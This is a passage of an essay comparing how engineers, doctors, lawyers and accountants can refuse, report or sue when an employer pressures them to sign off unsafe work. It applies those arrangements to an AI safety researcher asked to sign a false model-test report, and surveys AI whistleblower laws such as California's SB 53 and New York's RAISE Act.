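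However, the company, not its engineers, had the authority to consent. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Kilminster signed a recommendation to launch and faxed it to NASA shortly before midnight. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's management had overridden its engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer".

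Kilminster's signature also helped to hide the dispute. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard early the next morning that some people at Thiokol had objected. He did not tell the officials in charge of the launch because he had seen the signed fax and considered the matter settled. The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the commission that he had known nothing of the objection and would not have launched if he had.

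Accounts differ on whether anyone refused to sign. *Engineer who tried to stop Challenger launch donates papers to Chapman* (Chapman University, 2016) reports a talk in which Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said he had refused to sign the launch recommendation. An obituary carried by Michigan Public (2021) described signing and submitting the form as his job. But NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, told the commission that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents. Both men may have been honest, since Mulloy did not hear everything McDonald and Thiokol said to each other. If McDonald did refuse, it didn't stop the launch, because Kilminster's signature was enough. According to an NPR report carried by GPB, Thiokol later demoted McDonald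 for speaking up, and the demotion lasted until members of the commission and Congress intervened.

The launch might have gone ahead even if the law had required a licensed engineer to approve it. Lund was an engineer as well as a manager, and might have signed the recommendation himself. The evidence was also open to dispute. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger, and soot had got past the seals on a launch at 75°F too. A licensing board would have found it hard to punish Lund for a judgement that other engineers might defend.

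A signature requirement is supposed to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Lund testified that the burden was reversed that night. Thiokol was used to proving to NASA that its boosters were ready, but now it was trying to prove that they would fail, which it could not do. NASA already required contractors to certify in writing that their equipment was ready to fly, but the requirement failed, partly because the person who signed was a manager at a company that depended on NASA for business.

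Rockwell, the contractor that built the orbiter, also had doubts about the launch, but they had no effect because no one turned them into a plain refusal. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell told NASA that it could not assure safety with so much ice on the pad. Rocco Petrone, its president for space systems, thought this amounted to calling the launch unsafe. NASA's managers treated it as a reservation and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, and ice did not cause the accident. But an approval form would have forced Rockwell's managers to decide whether to sign.

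### Reservoir engineers

English and Welsh law gives engineers much more power over reservoirs. Parliament first regulated reservoir safety in 1930, after dams failed in Wales and Scotland. The current law is the *Reservoirs Act 1975*, though Scotland has since replaced it with its own statute.

The government appoints civil engineers to panels for five years at a time, after consulting the Institution of Civil Engineers, and can remove anyone who is unfit. Only panel engineers can do the work the Act reserves for them. The owner of a new reservoir may fill it only as the supervising panel engineer certifies. The engineer first issues a preliminary certificate that sets a water level and any conditions, and can give final approval only after at least three years. An engineer who has not given final approval after five years must explain why in writing.

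For a reservoir whose failure could endanger life, the owner must also arrange regular inspections by an independent panel engineer. The owner can hire the inspector as a consultant but not otherwise employ them, and the inspector cannot have business ties to the engineer who built the reservoir. If the inspector recommends safety measures, the owner must carry them out by the deadline in the inspector's report. A panel engineer supervises the work and certifies that it is complete. The inspector can require an owner to repair a dam, whereas an American engineer who withholds a seal can only stop something from going ahead.

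An owner who disagrees can appeal to a referee, another independent engineer. The two sides choose the referee together, or the government does if they cannot agree. The referee can change the recommendations, and the owner pays the costs. This is a sensible way to deal with an overcautious engineer, because someone competent reviews the technical question and the owner cannot decide it alone.

The inspector must send the regulator a copy of the report within 28 days of giving it to the owner, so the owner can't hide it. HSE's *Reservoirs and HSW act*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety agency, explains that the regulator also notices when no completion certificate arrives. If the signature is missing, the regulator knows that the owner may not have done the work. It can then order the owner to do the work, or do it and charge the owner.

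Owners who ignore safety recommendations commit an offence, as do those who, without a reasonable excuse, withhold information an engineer needs. Directors who consented to the offence are also guilty. But the Act does not specifically make it an offence to press an engineer for a milder report. The owner still chooses and pays the panel engineer who does the inspection, and can pick a different one next time. An engineer who wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient, though another panel engineer may later find what the first one overlooked.

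### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

No airliner can enter service in the United States without an airworthiness certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees in an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit inspect aircraft and issue some of these certificates on its behalf. Boeing chooses and pays the unit's members, but since 2022 the FAA has also had to approve new ones. Congress passed the law requiring this approval after two 737 MAX crashes. The same law prohibits supervisors at large aircraft manufacturers from interfering with ODA unit members' work.

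The advantages of this arrangement are that Boeing's employees know the aircraft far better than a small team of government inspectors could, and that they are present when problems appear. But their managers have delivery targets. In 2020 the FAA proposed fines of about $1.25 million, mostly over the way Boeing ran the unit. The agency alleged that members in two units had reported to managers outside the approved structure, and that other managers had put undue pressure on members between September 2018 and May 2019.

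In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed another $3,139,319 in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One finding closely resembled the failed test. A Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the member had determined that it did not meet the standards. The FAA did not disclose whether the member signed. The proposed total also covered hundreds of quality violations and the events around a door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. Boeing said it was reviewing the penalties and working to strengthen its safety culture (Claims Journal, *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations*, 2025).

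The FAA said it had used its maximum statutory penalty authority, but the sum is a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX. The alleged pressure of 2023–24 came after a similar allegation, a fine and a new law, which suggests that penalties of this size do not reliably deter such pressure. Boeing is probably more worried about the FAA's power to take back certification work. The agency stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and let the company resume issuing some of them only in September 2025.

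### Gas work in Massachusetts

Massachusetts quickly narrowed its utility exemption after a disaster. On 13 September 2018 a Columbia Gas crew was replacing an old main in the Merrimack Valley, north of Boston. Sensors on the old main still controlled the pressure in the system. When the crew took that main out of use, the sensors registered falling pressure, and the system pushed high-pressure gas into people's homes. Explosions and fires damaged more than a hundred buildings and killed one person. The work plan had not dealt with the sensors, and because of the exemption no licensed engineer had to approve the plan.

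NSPE says the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, spent several weeks discussing licensing with it. In November the board recommended that the state end the exemption and require an engineer's seal on utility drawings. Governor Baker (2018) sent the legislature a bill within a week. On 31 December he signed the resulting law, *An Act ensuring the safety and soundness of the commonwealth's natural gas* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2018), which took effect as an emergency measure.

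The law, Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 148*, is narrower than the recommendation. It covers gas companies rather than all utilities, and requires a stamp only on plans for work that "could pose a material risk to public safety". The state's utility regulator had to decide which work that was. It began in January 2019 with a short list of "complex jobs", according to APGA (2019), a trade association for publicly owned gas systems. The regulator, the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities (2021), did not adopt final rules until September 2021, just over three years after the explosions.

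Massachusetts adopted the rule to bring in expertise, and the leverage it gives engineers over their employers is a side effect. Nobody knows whether a licensed engineer would have caught the mistake. A gas company can use its own employee as the engineer, and can ask another licence holder if the first refuses. The company keeps the stamped plans in its files, where the state may audit them, so the regulator may never learn that one engineer refused before another agreed.

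### Chartered engineers

A British Chartered Engineer has no general equivalent of the American seal. The title shows that a professional body has judged the holder competent, and some clients or insurers require it by contract. There, a chartered engineer's refusal can hold up a project, but only until the client waives the condition. Even for reservoirs, the legal power comes from appointment to a government panel, and being chartered is not enough.

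### How much each signature is worth

The table shows who chooses the signer, whether the project's owner can find another, and what happens to an employer who interferes.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the signer | Can the owner replace the signer? | Penalty for an employer who interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt US manufacturer | The company | Yes, with anyone | None in licensing law |
| Massachusetts gas work | The gas company, from the state's licensed engineers | Yes, with another licensed engineer | No specific penalty for pressure in the stamp law, but using an unstamped plan breaks it |
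| Boeing staff signing for the FAA | Boeing, with FAA approval of new members | Yes, with another approved member | Fines, and possible loss of the right to certify |
| Reservoir inspector (England and Wales) | The owner, from a government panel | For the next inspection, but the existing report stands unless a referee changes it | Fines for withholding information or ignoring safety measures |
| Chartered Engineer (UK) | The employer or client | Usually, with anyone | None attached to the title |

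The right to replace the signer seems to matter most. Boeing faces the clearest penalties for interference, but it can still look for a more willing signer inside the company. A reservoir owner gains little from replacing an inspector who has already reported, even though there is no specific penalty for pressuring one. The reservoir rules also require little courage from the engineer, since by law the regulator receives unfavourable findings anyway.

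Today the AI safety researcher is in the same position as an engineer at an exempt manufacturer. If the law required a signature on the test report before the company could release the model, a rule like the one for Massachusetts gas work would stop a manager without a licence from signing in the researcher's place. But the company could still ask the researcher's licensed colleagues, and might find one willing to sign because they were new, ambitious or short of money.

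If the researcher signed on behalf of a regulator, as Boeing's staff do, the manager's instruction would break the law. The researcher could say so, which is easier than arguing about the manager's ethics. But the company would still decide the researcher's pay and promotion, and a fine of a few million dollars would do little to deter it if an early release were worth far more.

If AI companies had outside inspectors, as reservoirs do, the manager would gain much less from a false report. The inspector could demand the original results, and hiding them would be an offence. A referee could settle the harder disputes over whether a test measured anything worth measuring. The inspector could also approve a limited release first, much as a reservoir engineer allows an owner to fill a new reservoir only partway. Inspections would have to be much more frequent, because a dam may go ten years between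 them and AI companies release new models every few months. Outsiders would also know less about the model than the researcher does, and would depend on the company for access to it.

Any of these rules would require someone to decide what the signature meant. Engineers have building codes and long experience of how dams fail, so they can vouch for a design by sealing it. Nobody has a comparable standard for a safe AI model, so a researcher could honestly certify only that the model had passed or failed a particular test. That would be enough to stop the false report, but the company could still choose an easier test next time unless the signer also had to approve the test.

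## Reporting an employer, inside the firm and outside it

If the safety researcher refuses to sign the false report, the manager can still sign it, so the researcher has to tell someone with power over the manager. Professional rules and whistleblower laws generally expect an employee to record the concern first, then raise it with a manager, take it to the board, go to a regulator, and speak publicly only when the rest has failed. A licence can make the early steps compulsory and, for lawyers, can also prohibit the later ones.

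### Writing it down and telling a manager

The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers British doctors and can strike them off, requires them to speak up whenever they believe that a colleague, or the way their organisation works, is putting patients at risk. Under its guidance *Raising and acting on concerns about patient safety* (2012), a doctor normally goes first to a manager or senior clinician, and keeps a record of the concern and each step taken. The doctor doesn't have to wait for proof, and can justify raising a concern that turns out to be mistaken if the belief was honest and reasonable and the doctor used the proper channel. The guidance also forbids doctors to agree to contracts that would restrict them from raising concerns about patient safety.

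This duty also binds managers who are doctors. From 1990 Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist in Bristol, warned colleagues and managers that too many children were dying after heart surgery there. In 1998 the GMC struck off John Roylance, the hospital trust's chief executive, for failing to act on such warnings. Roylance worked only as a manager but was still a registered doctor, and the Privy Council, which then heard these appeals, upheld the decision. The GMC could not have disciplined a chief executive without a medical degree. Its action did little for Bolsin, who had already moved to Australia after struggling, by his own account, to find another post in Britain. Some employers have retaliated against whistleblowers by referring them to the GMC.

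American engineering boards commonly have a narrower rule. If a manager overrules a licensed engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger the public, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority, which can mean going outside the company straight away. But the rule binds only licence holders, so it does not cover most engineers in manufacturing.

No professional rule requires AI researchers to report anything unless they belong to a body such as ACM. A written record is still worth making, because in a later lawsuit the researcher may have to show that the company knew about the concern before it punished them. The safest record is probably a dated message on the company's own systems. Copying test results to a personal account may breach a confidentiality agreement, and would give the company a separate reason to dismiss the researcher.

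### How often doctors report each other

A duty to report has little effect if people ignore it. In 2009, Catherine DesRoches and colleagues surveyed a national sample of American doctors in seven specialties to find out how many had reported a colleague who was incompetent or impaired, for example by alcohol or illness (*JAMA*, 2010). Of the 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 (about 64%) replied.

Only 64% of respondents agreed that doctors should report such colleagues. Of the 309 doctors (17%) who had direct knowledge of one in their own hospital or practice, 67% said they had reported the colleague to a relevant authority. The most common reason for not reporting, given by 19% of the 309, was a belief that somebody else was dealing with the problem. Another 15% thought that nothing would happen, and 12% feared retribution. Martin Roland and colleagues compared these doctors with British ones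 in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2011 and found a broadly similar pattern.

These figures are old, and they probably overstate how often doctors report, since doctors were describing their own conduct. But they suggest that a licensed profession can get a majority of its members to report. In the earlier example, where exclusion from the field was twenty times as bad as dismissal, refusing was the better choice if *p*, the chance of detection and punishment, exceeded 5%. If one colleague knew about a false signature, and two-thirds of colleagues who knew reported it, a board would need to act on about one report in thirteen to reach that threshold.

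That calculation is too optimistic for the case of the failed test. A doctor who reports a drunk surgeon is usually helping the hospital, but a researcher who reports a colleague for signing what the manager wanted is also accusing the company, so fear of retribution would presumably be more common. The "relevant authority" in the survey could also be the doctor's own hospital, whereas an AI company that ordered the false report would not pass a complaint about it to a licensing board.

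### Going over the manager's head

Lawyers have the most detailed rules on this step. Under Model Rule 1.13, a company's lawyer represents the company and not its executives. If the lawyer knows that an executive is breaking the law in a matter the lawyer is working on, and that this is likely to injure the company substantially, the lawyer must act in the company's interest. That normally means taking the matter to someone more senior and, if necessary, to the board. A lawyer who believes the company dismissed them for doing so must make sure the board hears about the dismissal.

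The rule exists to protect the company, so danger to the public isn't enough to trigger it. The conduct must break the law or a legal duty to the company, and it must be likely to seriously harm the company.

Congress required a federal version in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then issued rules, known as Part 205, which took effect in August 2003. They apply to lawyers who represent securities issuers, mostly listed companies, in SEC matters. A lawyer who learns of credible evidence of a material violation of securities law, or of a breach of fiduciary duty, must tell the company's chief legal officer, who must look into it. If the lawyer doesn't receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, he or she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. A junior lawyer complies by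 telling a supervising lawyer.

If a listed AI company told its investors that a model had passed a test it had failed, a securities lawyer who saw the real result might well have to report it to the board. The researcher who ran the test would have no such duty. However, the company can satisfy Part 205 without admitting anything, for example by having another lawyer, with the directors' consent, review the evidence and advise that the company has an arguable ("colorable") defence.

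The SEC has hardly used these rules, and cases that punish a lawyer solely for failing to report up are extremely rare. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, complained in a 2022 speech that the agency had done too little with its power over lawyers. Nobody else can enforce Part 205, because it rules out private lawsuits.

Lawyers' habits can be a bigger obstacle than weak enforcement. In-house lawyers at General Motors spent years handling claims over crashes in which a faulty ignition switch cut the power and disabled the airbags. Outside lawyers warned them that juries might award punitive damages. An internal investigation by Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, found in 2014 that the in-house lawyers had not told the general counsel about the problem, which he learned of only that February. General Motors dismissed fifteen employees, including several lawyers.

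The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) dismissed three engineers in March 1972 for going over their managers' heads. Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee worked on San Francisco's new railway, whose trains were to run under automatic control. They thought the contractor was not testing the control system properly, but their managers took little notice. In late 1971 and early 1972 they passed their concerns to members of BART's board. One director made the criticisms public, but the board backed its managers. When the managers asked who had supplied the information, the engineers denied that they had.

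Passenger service began that September. On 2 October a train at Fremont sped up when it should have slowed and ran off the end of the track, injuring several people. A faulty component in the control system caused the accident. The engineers had complained about testing in general rather than about that component, so the accident only partly vindicated them.

The engineers sued, and in January 1975 the IEEE filed an *amicus curiae* brief, arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied promise to protect public safety, so an employer breaks the contract by dismissing an engineer for keeping that promise. This was the first of several attempts to base a dismissal claim on an ethics code. The engineers settled for a reported $75,000 between them, so no court ruled on the argument. Their false denials had weakened the case. If they had been able to report to the board anonymously,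 they might not have faced the questions they answered falsely.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text published by FindLaw, it requires the largest AI companies, which it calls "large frontier developers", to let their safety staff report serious dangers anonymously within the company. The company must update the person who reported every month, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

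A report of the failed test would therefore reach the board without the manager's permission, but it might arrive three months later, after the company had released the model. Anonymity also gives a researcher little protection when only two or three people saw the test. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel, but "reasonable cause to believe" to be protected against retaliation. Someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under that section.

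### When a lawyer may tell an outsider

If the board does nothing, a British doctor should go to a regulator or another outside body with authority to act. Reporting outside is much harder for a lawyer, because Model Rule 1.6 makes nearly everything learned while representing a client confidential.

The rule has exceptions. A lawyer may disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, or to prevent or repair serious financial harm from a crime or fraud in which the client used the lawyer's services. Rule 1.13 also permits disclosure when the board fails to address a clear violation of law, but only as far as necessary to protect the company from substantial injury. None of these exceptions requires disclosure. State rules vary considerably. New Jersey requires lawyers to report some planned crimes and frauds, while California permits disclosure only to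 prevent a crime likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. California's version of Rule 1.13 does not let a lawyer take confidential information outside the company.

Suppose an in-house lawyer at a San Francisco AI company learns about the false test report. The lawyer usually can't take it to the state's attorney general unless a crime is likely to kill or seriously injure somebody. The researcher, who is unlicensed, is freer to do so and may have legal protection.

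The SEC's whistleblower programme also treats lawyers differently from other employees. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop employees from telling the SEC about possible securities violations, and in large cases an informant can collect 10 to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC generally refuses to pay lawyers for information they obtained by representing the company, unless Part 205 or a state's ethics rules permitted them to disclose it.

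Strict confidentiality can have terrible results. In 1982 two Chicago lawyers, Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz, learned from their client Andrew Wilson that he had committed a murder for which the police had arrested Alton Logan. They told no one until Wilson died in 2007, and Logan spent 26 years in prison. The usual defence of the rule is that clients tell their lawyers the truth only because it will stay confidential, and that lawyers who know the truth can talk clients out of breaking the law. This is plausible when the client might listen, but it is a poor reason for silence once a company's board has heard its lawyer's advice and rejected it.

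Part 205 loosens the rule slightly. A lawyer may tell the SEC about a material violation without the company's consent if this is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. In November 2002 the SEC had proposed a much stronger rule, which became known as "noisy withdrawal". If the company did not respond properly and serious harm was under way or imminent, its outside lawyer would have had to resign and tell the SEC within one business day that the reason was "professional considerations". In-house lawyers could have kept their jobs, but both they and outside lawyers would have had to disown any tainted document filed with the SEC.

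The lawyer would not have had to explain what was wrong, but the SEC would have known which company to investigate. Executives would have known this too, so they would have taken a lawyer's threat to resign seriously. Bar associations objected that lawyers would become informants and that clients would stop confiding in them. In January 2003 the SEC suggested that the company could report the lawyer's withdrawal instead, but it never adopted either version.

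### What AI staff may tell a regulator

The table lists the main laws for AI staff as of December 2026. New York has two rows because its AI statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general law.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | Outside recipients | Main remedies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for legal violations only | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Attorney general or a federal authority | Injunctions, legal fees, burden of proof on the employer | In force since 1 January 2026 |
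| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | None | None | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York labour law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Suspected illegality, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, usually after telling a supervisor | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages in bad cases | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives who suffer retaliation at work | Breaches of the AI Act | National authorities and EU bodies; the public in some cases | Interim relief, compensation, burden of proof on the employer | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
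| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and independent contractors | AI security vulnerabilities and violations | Regulators, the Justice Department or Congress | Double back pay, legal fees, no forced arbitration | A bill, not law |

How much SB 53 helps the researcher depends on what the test measured. The definitions published by FindLaw limit "catastrophic risk" to a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If the failed test showed that the model could help someone make a nerve agent, the researcher could probably tell the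 attorney general. If it showed that the model encouraged suicidal users to harm themselves, the researcher probably couldn't use this provision, even if hundreds of people eventually died.

The researcher may have an easier route if the company publishes the false result. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI explains that any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken this rule can report it under California's general whistleblower law. The researcher then has to show only a reasonable belief that the statement was false, which is much easier than estimating how many people a model might kill.

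Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the law's definition of a "covered employee" quite narrow. LawAI thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, though a court might limit it to those who handle catastrophic risks. Either reading should cover the researcher in the example. It probably would not cover a contractor doing the same test, and AI companies often use contractors to test their models. The law also does not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models. That omission seems more serious now that one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 has blamed a dispute over communications with METR.

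Covered employees who sue have an advantage. Once they show that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court deciding whether to issue a temporary order must consider the chilling effect on other staff, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. LawAI also doubts that a report would achieve much, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law.

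New York, by contrast, dropped a section of its RAISE Act that protected staff who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment, but in both accounts the final law lacks it.

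This may matter less than it seems, because New York's general law protects employees better in some ways than California's special one. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* has no 50-person threshold, covers individual contractors, and protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or dangerous. A researcher in New York who declined to sign a dangerous false report would therefore have some standing to refuse, even without a licence. The employer can still defend itself by showing that it had other grounds for the dismissal, and does not have to meet California's higher standard of proof.

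The EU directive protects the widest group, but only for reports about breaches of the law. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission fine a provider that gives misleading information in response to its requests. If the company sent the false report to the Commission, an employee in Paris could tell the Commission without telling the manager first. An employee in San Francisco could send the same information, but would struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer. The directive also leaves national rules on legal professional privilege in place, so a company's lawyer may again be less free to speak than the researcher.

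The American bill would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* summarises it as covering both employees and contractors, and reports made inside or outside the company. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

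### Speaking publicly

The GMC allows doctors to go public only if they have done all they can inside the organisation and with outside bodies, have good reason to think that patients are still at risk, and do not reveal confidential information about patients. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition; health care employer who penalizes employees because of complaints* goes further by allowing health care workers to report unsafe and unlawful patient care to the news media or on social media, usually after giving a supervisor a chance to correct it. This protection covers people who do health care work whether or not they hold a licence, so a legislature could write the same rule for AI staff without first creating a profession.

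So far New York has not done so, and SB 53 doesn't mention the press either. The EU directive does protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

AI researchers were asking for this freedom before any of the AI-specific protections took effect. In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned. He refused to sign an exit agreement that barred criticism of the company, and risked losing shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, values the shares at nearly $2 million in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former staff from the non-disparagement terms.

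On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, including all four current OpenAI employees, stayed anonymous. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risks, set up anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these laws "focus on illegal activity", as The Hill reported, while regulators did not yet cover many AI risks. SB 53 partly answers that objection by protecting reports of some dangers that break no law, but it does not address the broader request to be able to warn the public.

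Google DeepMind's British staff raised the issue again in late 2026. Two researchers had resigned in October over the company's military work, which led colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). They found a non-disparagement clause that lasted for life. Unlike a confidentiality clause, which protects secrets, it can prohibit criticism based entirely on public information. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause. Some petitioned their managers to remove it, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

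Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, such clauses can't stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which includes a reasonable report, made in the public interest, of danger to someone's health or safety. But the conditions for telling a journalist are much stricter than those for telling the employer, and general criticism of a company's strategy or customers may not qualify. An employee who is unsure whether a disclosure would be protected has good reason to say nothing. Wilkins quotes one member of staff who thought that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

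Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left over Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the Pentagon, spoke out despite the clause. Liguori said in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) that dismissal had always seemed an acceptable risk, but that a lawsuit from Google was a different matter. In the first week of November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised Google. The company has also dropped the clause from new contracts but has not rewritten the old ones.

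This was a real concession, and the staff won it without a licence or a professional body. However, a promise not to enforce a contract is weaker than a release from it, and Google's current employees gain nothing until they leave. Even then they must keep the company's secrets, so a former researcher could call Google reckless but might not be able to publish the test result that showed it. A British doctor could not properly have accepted a clause that restricted raising patient safety concerns. If AI researchers held licences with a similar condition, and the law reserved their work for licence holders, a company that insisted on such a clause could not lawfully hire anyone to do that work.

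## Suing after dismissal for following an ethics code

If the company dismisses the researcher for refusing to sign the false report, the researcher's remaining option is to sue. American at-will employees have two main arguments. The first is that the dismissal violated public policy. Most states treat this as a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award damages, sometimes including punitive damages to deter the employer. By the early 1990s, 43 jurisdictions had accepted some form of this argument, according to a count cited in the Supreme Court of California's *General Dynamics Corp. v. Superior Court (Rose)* (1994). The second is that the employment contract contained an unwritten promise to let professionals follow their profession's rules. This argument matters most in New York, whose courts reject the public policy claim.

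A lawsuit rarely stops the release of a model, because it normally brings money, years later. But the prospect of damages makes refusing less costly. If a court would award damages *D* with probability *q*, the earlier condition for refusing, which weighed the risk of exclusion (*p* × *C*) against the cost of losing the job (*J*), becomes

*p* × *C* > *J* − *q* × *D*.

An unlicensed researcher has no licence to lose, so refusing makes financial sense only if the expected award exceeds the cost of losing the job. This will rarely be true, because damages mostly replace lost pay. Still, a good chance of winning would make refusal easier for someone who already wanted to refuse for reasons of conscience.

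### A doctor's objection to saccharin

Grace Pierce, a doctor, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. In 1975 her team was developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. Apparently after a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the existing formula. Ortho took Pierce off the project, and she resigned, believing that the company was demoting her.

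In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed that Pierce had lost the job because of this dispute. It ruled that employees can sue over a dismissal "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from statutes, regulations, court decisions and, "in certain instances", a professional code of ethics. A code that serves only the profession's own interests would probably not count, and personal morals never do.

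Pierce still lost, without a trial. She relied on the Hippocratic oath, but the court found its promise to do no harm too general to forbid research that did not yet involve patients. Ortho had to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 30 days to object before testing the drug on people, so Pierce could not have harmed anyone by continuing to work. She also accepted that saccharin's safety was debatable and that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. The court predicted "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued.

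Justice Morris Pashman, dissenting, cited more specific rules, including the Declaration of Helsinki on medical experiments and New Jersey's law against gross malpractice. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on any of them. Relying on them might not have saved the claim, because the research codes he quoted governed experiments on people, and Ortho was only preparing to ask for permission to start them.

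The AI researcher has a stronger case than Pierce on the facts, since nobody at the company can honestly believe the model passed. The Supreme Court of New Jersey quoted a law professor's example of an engineer who must falsify data or lose the job. But the researcher would still have to name the public policy the false report violated.

New Jersey later built on the ruling with a whistleblower statute, which has helped scientists who need no licence. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation*, a company toxicologist had objected to selling petrol in Japan that contained 5% or more benzene, which can cause leukaemia. The court found that selling it was incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy. The statute also covers "watchdog" employees, whose job is to raise safety problems. As the law firm Seyfarth explained, an appeal court had required them to exhaust every internal channel or refuse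 to take part. The state's supreme court removed that extra requirement in 2015.

### An accountant with a state rule to cite

Diana Mariani, a certified public accountant, worked for Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado. Her supervisor told her to find benefits in a proposed merger with the Blue Cross companies in New Mexico and Nevada. She found none, because both companies were insolvent. She testified that the supervisor threatened to dismiss her, and that managers replaced information in the merger documents with misleading claims. The company dismissed her in February 1991 and said it was restructuring the department.

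In *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996), the Supreme Court of Colorado ordered a new trial after the trial judge had rejected Mariani's public policy claim. It accepted that a professional rule can express public policy if it protects the public, is more than technical and gives clear guidance on what to do. A court must also weigh the public interest against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

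The accountants' rule met these conditions. Under it, an accountant could not "knowingly misrepresent facts, nor subordinate his judgment to others". A state board wrote the rule under powers from the legislature and could discipline accountants who broke it. ACM's code forbids the same conduct, but no legislature has authorised ACM to write rules for AI work.

A Colorado employee must also show that the employer ordered an illegal act, that refusing led to the dismissal, and that the employer knew or should have known the reason for the refusal. The court interpreted refusal broadly to include objecting and then not doing what the employer wants, so withholding a signature would probably be enough. Mariani's claim survived even though the merger documents never reached the state's insurance regulator.

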